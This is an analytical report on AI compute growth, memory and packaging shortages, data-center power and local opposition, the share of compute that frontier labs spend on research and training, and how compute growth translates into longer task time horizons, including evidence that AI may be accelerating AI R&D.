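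There is less evidence that the largest sites are growing faster than before. The performance of leading AI supercomputers had already been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2019. When Epoch AI allowed for errors in its data on recent sites, its estimates of recent growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which includes the old rate. It also expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Hyperion, with a projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2028, would then bring the record back to its trend.

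So the study looks too pessimistic about data centers, at least up to about a gigawatt. Its last row, on chip factories, has held up better. By 2026 the AI industry as a whole was spending far more than $300 billion a year, and its most serious shortage was one that only chip factories could fix.

### Packaging and memory

In 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the limits on chip output. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, packages logic and memory together on a thin layer of silicon with thousands of short connections between them. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections for a modern AI chip.

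Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. They could get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. They had almost nobody to outbid for packaging and memory, so AI chip output could grow only as fast as suppliers of those two added capacity.

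As TSMC added packaging capacity, its output rose from about 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 at the end of 2024 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and memory then replaced it. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in large volumes, and all three had effectively sold out. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them.

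The shortage spread in 2026 to ordinary DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. AI companies need that too, because agents do much of their work on conventional servers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports figures from the research firm Counterpoint for the third quarter of 2026. DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, up 369 percent, or over $150 billion, from a year earlier, while manufacturers shipped only about 4 percent more memory. Prices were therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

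Extra spending in a market like this mostly raises prices. It can still move memory from phones and laptops to data centers, and the promise of high profits encourages manufacturers to build factories, but that takes years.

When memory prices rise, the price of AI chips rises by a smaller percentage. High-bandwidth memory made up 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But components accounted for only about a quarter of what buyers paid for chips, and much of the rest was profit for the designers. If the price of this memory doubled and designers passed on the whole increase, AI chips would cost about 16 percent more. Compute per dollar would still improve that year, but by about 28 percent instead of 49 percent. Higher prices for conventional memory would add to the cost of the same data centers.

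DRAM prices are rising more slowly now, but supply is still tight. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for the next two to three quarters. Suppliers expect tight conditions into 2028.

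The biggest buyers have protected themselves with contracts. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that memory makers have committed up to 70 percent of their capacity under three- to five-year agreements. These agreements make the buyers' expansion more certain, but they may leave little for a newcomer to buy, even one with plenty of cash.

Advanced logic could be next. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which began shipping in 2026, use a newer manufacturing process than Blackwell, and AI will take a larger share of capacity at the factories that run it. AI companies can still outbid phone makers for that capacity, but as their share grows, less remains for them to take from other buyers.

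### Power and permission

Power equipment is a small part of a data center's cost. Generators and turbines account for about 6 percent, transformers for 5 percent and backup power for 4 percent, according to figures from the research firm Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. On a $38 billion site, generators and turbines would cost about $2.3 billion and transformers about $1.9 billion.

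A late transformer can cost far more than its price if it leaves a finished data center without electricity. Epoch AI's model spreads the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site over the life of its equipment, which comes to about $7.6 billion a year, so a finished site without power wastes more than $600 million a month. Electricity for the same site costs about $600 million a year at average US industrial prices. An owner could pay twice the normal price for power for a year and still save money if that got the site running a little over a month sooner.

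Developers are willing to build their own power plants partly because getting a grid connection can be slow. A utility has to study each large connection request, and often has to build new lines and substations before it can supply the site. New requests join a queue behind earlier ones. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed sites still plan to generate all their power off the grid, while a growing number of projects combine grid power with their own.

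Private power plants can also cause delays. Large US plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Smaller turbines and engines are quicker to install but still need air-quality permits, which Stargate Frontier did not get until November.

Chips can end up waiting for buildings and power, but nobody publishes a count of how many do. The gap between chips sold and chips running would overstate the number, because it also includes chips going through ordinary shipping and installation. The late deliveries that led Microsoft to trim its 2026 budget are more direct evidence of hold-ups, but the cut was only about 3 percent, so the delays were a minor problem.

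Local opposition may become a bigger obstacle. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

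These votes probably came too late to affect much of the capacity due in 2027, since most of those sites are already under construction. They matter more for projects that still need land and permits. Developers can look for towns more willing to accept them, but the best sites have spare power nearby, and moving can mean joining a new queue for a grid connection.

They can also go abroad, and some were doing so before the vote. North America's share of the power capacity in new proposals for giant data centers fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent. Total proposals stayed at record levels. Opposition in the United States may therefore affect the location of data centers more than the total amount built, at least while companies can still get chips.

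### How fast new compute is growing

Bigger budgets, better chips and shortages all affect how much computing power chip designers sell each quarter. Epoch AI estimates that these quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in large numbers. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months.

The four largest spenders' capex nearly tripled between 2024 and 2026, rising by a larger amount each year. The amount of new compute also grew each year, but its growth rate did not rise and stayed well below that of 2023. Without the extra money, compute sales would have grown only as fast as chips improved, or about 1.5-fold a year.

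Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence is weak. Epoch AI finds that the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia hadn't recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. By contrast, Broadcom, which helps Google produce its chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. This is only one quarter from one supplier, but it makes a lull more plausible than a lasting slowdown.

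The total stock of compute has grown faster than sales, but the 3.3-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimated won't last if sales keep growing 2.5-fold. Recent sales make up most of the stock, so the stock's growth rate will gradually fall toward that of sales. A lab that wants its compute to grow fourfold a year will then need a larger share of the world's chips each year.

Analysts expect the four companies' capex to grow about 42 percent in 2027. If compute per dollar keeps rising 45 percent a year and chip purchases rise in line with capex, sales of new compute would grow about 2.1-fold. Maintaining even the current 2.5-fold rate would take another year of 70 percent growth in capex, to about $1.24 trillion, $200 billion more than the consensus forecast.

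## How much of the spending reaches frontier research

Most of the world's AI compute is used for purposes other than developing frontier models, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, renting capacity to other businesses, and answering customers' questions. Frontier labs use part of the total, their research uses part of that, and the training runs that produce released models use a smaller part still. There is also less evidence about the narrower categories.

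### The labs' share

Companies that own AI chips often rent them out, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-supplied labs were using. The last column compares this with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide.

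| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (millions) | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% |

If new chips took two quarters to enter service instead of one, the world total would be only about 12 million. The labs' total would also be lower, because Epoch AI bases its figures for DeepMind and Meta on their parent companies' chip purchases. The five labs' share would be about 47 percent, so they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute under either assumption.

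OpenAI's figure is one of the firmest. The company disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) matches each year's new capacity to the Nvidia chips on sale at the time. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 and typical rental prices, came to 1.64 million, close to the first result.

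Anthropic's figure depends on OpenAI's memo to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate is imperfect evidence, and this one doesn't fit well with Anthropic's cloud bill, which was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is believable.

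The Google and Meta figures involve much more guesswork. Alphabet's chief financial officer said about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Google Cloud rents chips to outsiders, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. For Meta, it assumes the frontier lab got about half of the company's compute, with a range from a third to four-fifths, and calls this assumption "vibe-sy".

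The labs' totals also differ in what they include. Cloud companies run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI counts that compute as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Including that compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25 percent and the five labs' share to about 41 percent.

### Research or customers

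Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute between research and inference. The estimates below come from leaked documents, press reports and companies' filings for public share offerings.

| Lab and period | Research compute ($ billion) | Inference ($ billion) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 8 | about 8 | about 50% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | 10.6 | 6.0 | 64% |
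| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.142 | 0.038 | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 95% |

The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents investors received that September, so they include a projection for the last quarter. The documents list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024, and added this to training to get $5 billion. That is about 74 percent of the total for training, research and inference. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the share would be about 77 percent, so the assumption doesn't matter much.

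OpenAI's research share fell in 2025, but estimates differ on how far. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate a roughly even split between research and serving customers. OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified, point to a higher research share. Zitron reported from them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for costs of revenue, mainly the costs of serving customers. The research payment to Microsoft alone is larger than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's research compute. But that payment may cover services besides compute, and OpenAI also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave, so neither split is exact.

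This shift slowed the growth of OpenAI's research compute. The company's total compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, but its research compute grew only about three- to fourfold, if each year's split is applied to the year-end totals.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 inference spending indirectly. A reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI treated all of that as compute. Some of it probably went to other things, in which case the true research share was above 60 percent.

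Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports newer numbers from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, published before its planned stock market listing. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast at the time, so sales growth doesn't have to take compute away from research, at least while a lab can get more chips.

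The filing also supports the older estimate. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $4.38 billion for the first nine months of 2025. To reach Epoch AI's full-year total of $6.8 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is plausible because it spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

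MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese labs that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Research took a large share of their spending because they had little revenue and so little inference to pay for. That share is a poor guide to how OpenAI or Google divides its compute.

### Final training runs

Before a final training run, labs test ideas in experiments at various scales and generate synthetic data. They also train models that they never release, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Its training run used 32,000 H100s and was Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025.

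In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The share was small at all three labs, even though OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in the period they studied, more than 20 times as much as either MiniMax ($141 million) or Z.ai ($216 million).

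Denain and Wu took the research budgets from company documents and matched them with models released about a quarter later, because labs pay for a run before they release its model. They then estimated how many calculations each run needed and converted these to dollars:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a run achieves. Suppose a run needs 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and utilization is 25 percent. The run takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

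For OpenAI, the biggest uncertainty is the cost of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about how much computation the model used, so it based its cost estimate on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low values together give $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. All three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but even the highest cost would be less than a quarter of the $5 billion research budget.

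MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. That figure is too low because the research budget still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its research figure covers only payments to outside cloud providers, not the cost of its own hardware.

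These percentages are also shares of spending, not of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, while researchers debug code, restart failed jobs or wait for the next test. If final runs use chips twice as efficiently as other research does, a final run that takes 10 percent of the money performs 18 percent of the calculations.

A lab behind the frontier should be able to skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three labs are too few to settle the question.

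### From world compute to released models

The table below combines these estimates for OpenAI, using its 2024 splits. The last two columns extend the calculation to all five labs, assuming that 60 percent of their compute goes to research, as at Anthropic in 2025, and that 10 to 23 percent of research compute goes to final runs.

| Level | OpenAI (H100-equivalents) | Share of world | Five labs (H100-equivalents) | Share of world |
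|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operating AI compute | 16 million | 100% | 16 million | 100% |
| Lab compute | 1.7 million | 10.6% | 6.1 million | 38% |
| Research compute | 1.2 million | 7.5% | 3.7 million | 23% |
| Final training runs | 120,000 | 0.75% | 370,000–840,000 | 2–5% |

Less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute therefore went into the final training runs of OpenAI's released models. This estimate applies spending shares from 2024 to chips that were running at the end of 2025. Using OpenAI's smaller share of world compute in 2024 would lower it to about 0.5 percent, as would using the even split between research and inference for 2025. Assuming that new chips took longer to start running would raise it to about 1 percent, and adjusting for the better utilization of final runs would raise it further, but none of these corrections brings it near 5 percent.

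The five-lab estimate is rougher, because DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI may divide their compute quite differently, but it suggests that about a quarter of the world's AI compute goes to frontier research. Treating all AI spending as investment in better frontier models would therefore overestimate that investment about fourfold. Most of the investment goes to work other than final runs, so counting only those runs would greatly underestimate it.

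### What the other compute does

Recommender systems do little directly to advance frontier capability. They are large models that predict which posts, videos or advertisements will hold a person's attention. They now use the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so more ideas have passed from language models to recommenders than the other way. Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes these systems. This made commercial sense, since Meta credited AI recommendations with much of a 30 percent rise in time spent on Instagram videos. The resulting advertising profits help pay for Meta's frontier lab.

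Cloud customers also contribute little directly to frontier research. They include developers of smaller language models and companies that use AI for biology, robotics or video. Some publish ideas that frontier labs can use, but most of their computing serves their own products.

Inference helps frontier research indirectly, mainly by earning money that can help pay for more research chips later. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Inference can also produce training data, as MiniMax's use of Claude shows, though in that case a competitor benefited.

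Experiments contribute most directly, even though they don't produce a released model. Researchers use them to find better methods and to avoid spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run that fails. Because experiments take up a large share of research compute, a lab can also shift some of that compute to final training runs. In 2024, OpenAI could have quadrupled the compute for its final runs without renting another chip, by raising their share of research compute from 10 to 40 percent. It would then have had a third less compute for everything else, and probably fewer good ideas for the next model.

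### How long labs can outgrow the industry

Frontier labs can get more compute because the world's supply grows or because they take a larger share of it. Dean's hardware forecast for *AI 2027* relied on both, with the leading lab's share rising 1.5-fold a year. The share can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100%.

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates the consequences by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and that these growth rates continue. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

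Share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The two labs' share of compute reaches 27 percent after one year, doubles from its starting level in about two and a half years, and passes 80 percent within five. By then, they have almost no compute left to take over from other companies. If DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also grow this fast, that point comes sooner, because the five labs together start with nearly twice as large a share.

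OpenAI and Anthropic had 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18 percent of the world total. Newer spending figures suggest that they have kept growing quickly. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $433 million for the whole of 2023, but almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

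OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic will spend about $29 billion that year if its fourth-quarter spending matches its third. Together, the two labs would then spend $79 billion, 3.4 times the $23 billion they spent in 2025.

How much extra compute this buys depends on prices. If the labs got the full 45 percent yearly improvement in compute per dollar, their compute would grow about fivefold. They probably got less, because chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026 as supply tightened. Sacra reports that the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, and that the company blamed mainly $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Epoch AI's estimate of about fourfold growth in 2026 is a reasonable middle figure.

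The growth rate of the world's stock of AI compute matters just as much, and it will be lower if chip sales keep growing only 2.5-fold a year. The table starts from the same 20 percent share at the end of 2025 and applies different growth rates.

| Yearly growth of the two labs' compute | Yearly growth of world compute | Share doubles in | Share reaches 80% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
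| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3.4-fold | 3-fold | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 3.4-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |

Small changes in either growth rate shift the date when the headroom runs out by years. If the labs keep growing fourfold while the world slows to 2.5-fold, their share reaches 80 percent in late 2028. In practice the limit is probably lower, since Google and Meta are unlikely to give up profitable recommender systems to make room for a competitor.

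The labs also have to compete for this compute with other buyers, who have reserved much of it under long-term contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic but also compete with it, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first. Anthropic has responded by signing contracts early and planning its own data centers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure, some lasting up to 20 years. Anthropic would take about 14 years to spend that much at its third-quarter 2026 pace, so it clearly expects to keep growing.

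For a few years, frontier compute can grow faster than total AI investment, so the slowdown in capital spending that analysts expect for 2027 matters less for frontier research than it appears to. After that, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. To keep it growing fourfold a year, with chips improving 45 percent a year, AI investment would have to grow about 2.8-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that would mean $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $7.6 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Otherwise, the labs would still gain compute each year from new and better chips, but more slowly than before.

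## How much capability extra compute buys

Growth in frontier labs' compute will probably slow within a few years. How much that matters depends on how much capability each increase in compute adds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, November 2025) gives the most explicit estimate. It derives a formula that converts growth in a lab's compute into growth in the time horizon of its models.

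### The formula

The derivation starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50 percent success, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. F can be any smooth function.

In the next equation, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on experimental compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

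Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as algorithms get better. If a lab kept its experimental compute constant, its algorithms would improve by a smaller percentage each year. If experimental compute E grows at a steady rate, the rate of algorithmic progress soon settles at λ/β times that rate.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker then assume that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Combining the two equations gives their main result:

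growth(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth(compute)

Growth here means the change in the logarithm, so fourfold growth counts as twice as much as twofold growth. The elasticity γ is the percentage change in the time horizon when training compute rises by one percent, with algorithms held fixed. It is estimated at about 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The assumed value of λ/β is about 0.95, an earlier estimate for OpenAI, which means algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

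Multiplying 0.454 by 1.95 gives about 0.89. Better algorithms account for nearly half of that, and larger training runs account for the rest. The table applies the formula to several growth rates.

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of time horizon | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 13.6 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 10.3 months |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 8.6 months |
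| 4-fold | 3.4-fold | 6.8 months |
| 10.5-fold | 8-fold | 4 months |

The fourfold row roughly matches the trend from 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon doubled about every seven months. This gives mild support to the estimate of γ, which came from different data.

### The evidence for it

The formula works for forecasting only if γ stays roughly constant as compute grows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but differ greatly in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

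A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest one. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but relies on only two model families, Qwen and Llama. The time horizons for Qwen are inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. Neither family includes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and account for much of the progress since late 2024.

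A version of the formula in which γ falls as compute grows fits slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972. With such diminishing returns, a slowdown in compute would delay milestones more, because a lab would need even more compute to reach each one.

### How long a slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated the effect of a slowdown in compute growth using OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025. In these projections, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows.

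If the old trend had continued, AI models would have completed month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a lab reaches the easier ones while its compute is still growing quickly. Week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability are delayed by only two years, or seven if γ declines.

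The projected delays deserve more attention than the projected dates, which already look too late. The delays also depend on OpenAI's forecast of its own spending, and big AI spenders have tended to underestimate how much they will spend.

Allowing for human researchers changes these results only slightly. But if AI systems could do the research, a better model would supply more and better research labor, which would find better algorithms and produce a still better model. Capability could then accelerate even while compute grew at a constant rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker rule out this feedback by assuming that compute, not labor, limits algorithmic progress, and they say their formula would stop working if the feedback occurred.

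### Better algorithms may need bigger budgets

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that some of the most important algorithmic improvements are worth far more at large scale. The formula doesn't account for this, because it treats a better algorithm as equally valuable to every lab.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" tries to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments replaced the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements less than doubled efficiency, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Even after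 adding published estimates for changes it hadn't tested, the paper could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

Much of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the scale. An LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

The second scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Around 2020, developers following an influential recipe made models too large and trained them on too little text. This mistake did little harm in small models, but the harm grew with scale. A better recipe replaced that recipe in 2022.

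The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues studied together give a 3,360-fold gain when extrapolated to 2023 compute levels. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352-fold, the better recipe 3.7-fold, and everything else about 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88 percent of the total.

This strengthens the case that money drives progress. A developer who adopted the transformer in 2017 got some of the benefit immediately and the rest only by training much larger models. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas therefore came from a few old ones that became more useful as budgets rose. If compute stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would slow even if researchers stayed as inventive. Labs may also need expensive experiments to recognize such ideas, since small tests can make them look unimportant.

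The evidence involves a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. The study also stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning depends on scale in the same way.

### Progress sped up more than compute did

Data from 2025 and 2026, when progress clearly accelerated, provide a harder test of the formula. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, including the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a separate, steeper line for reasoning models described progress best. These models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that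 allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

The three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much.

Epoch AI later found that the record on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 168 on the trend line. The jump may be smaller than the 8 points between these records, because GPT-6 Astra's score had been revised to 169 by then.

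The latest time horizons are less precise because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR added this warning in May 2026 along with its result for Claude Mythos Preview, so that model had probably reached about 16 hours. GPT-5, added nine months earlier, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If Mythos Preview did reach 16 hours, the horizon grew sevenfold in those nine months, doubling about every three months. Even if it doubled only every four months, AI models would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, two years ahead of the old trend.

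METR's next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Flaws in the measurements probably don't explain the acceleration. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the estimates of how long human experts need for each task. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of about two, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

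*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a different problem. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes, so a model's time horizon can rise through this range with little improvement in the model. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate some earlier progress and distort the estimate of γ. It can't explain the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already beyond that range.

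Compute growth didn't speed up nearly as much. Under the formula, compute would have to grow 10.5-fold a year for the time horizon to double every four months. In 2025 OpenAI's research compute grew only three- to fourfold, and worldwide sales of AI computing power grew even more slowly.

If compute grows fourfold a year, the formula predicts that the time horizon will grow 3.4-fold a year. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows eightfold a year, so something other than compute growth contributed the remaining factor of 2.3.

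Reinforcement learning is the obvious possible explanation for the faster growth. Labs used little compute for it before 2024, so they could increase its share very quickly without increasing their total compute as quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget and can no longer grow faster than the total. The record scores of November 2026 do not yet show that slowdown.

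### Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI systems may also have started to supply the research labor that the formula leaves out. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating this at Anthropic for its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

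The investigation had unusual access to internal data, but outsiders can't fully check its conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic had improved relatively slowly before October 2025, which could make its later progress look more exceptional. Some of the strongest evidence comes from unreleased models, and Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with no lasting change in pace.

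Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR gave AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can think of more experiments, which gives the lab a strong reason to buy more compute to run them. Growth in training compute would not reflect this extra compute, because most research compute goes to experiments.

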